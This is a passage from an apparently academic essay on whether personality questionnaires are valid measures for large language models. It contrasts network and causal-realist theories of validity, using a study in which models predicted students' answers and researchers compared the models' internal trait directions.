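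Dividing the work in this way is a good plan for collecting evidence, but it runs into trouble when the accounts disagree about one test. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) comes close to a real case. The researchers gave 14 models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and had the models predict each student's answers to six others. The larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations between human traits but exaggerated it. On a measure where 1 means the correlations are as strong as in the human data, an instruction-trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 1.53, and the base version without that training scored 1.28.

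Hsu and colleagues then extracted a direction for each of 16 traits and checked whether traits that go together in people had similar directions. The match was 0.66 in the trained model and 0.13 in the base version. Two models can thus both reproduce the human network in their answers even though, at least by this method, only one shows a similar arrangement inside. Exploratory steering gave weak and inconsistent results, and Hsu and colleagues do not claim that the directions cause the answers. The models may simply have learned which answers go together in people.

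Suppose that a chat model's agreeableness scores fitted the human network perfectly, but changing its agreeableness never changed its score. A strict network theorist would call the questionnaire valid, and a causal realist would call it invalid. The reverse can happen too. In the earlier example where response bias accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, the scale was valid on Borsboom's account, but its totals would barely show the correlations that a network predicts for agreeableness.

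Freiesleben tries to narrow the gap by noting that causes normally produce correlations, so a network that describes real causes should at least fit the data. Where no such causes exist, the fit still partially justifies using psychological words about models. But causes do not always produce correlations, as Borsboom's metre stick illustrates. A partial justification for calling a model agreeable is also of little use to someone who wants to know whether it will respond kindly to them outside a questionnaire.

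A researcher could avoid the conflict by reporting two findings, that the scores fit the human pattern and that agreeableness does not affect them. Both can be true only if "agreeableness" in the second finding refers to something other than a position in the network. Anyone who reports both therefore accepts the realist's distinction between an attribute and the construct researchers use to describe it. A strict network theorist would have to reject the second finding as meaningless or add the missing effect to the network, which would then no longer fit.
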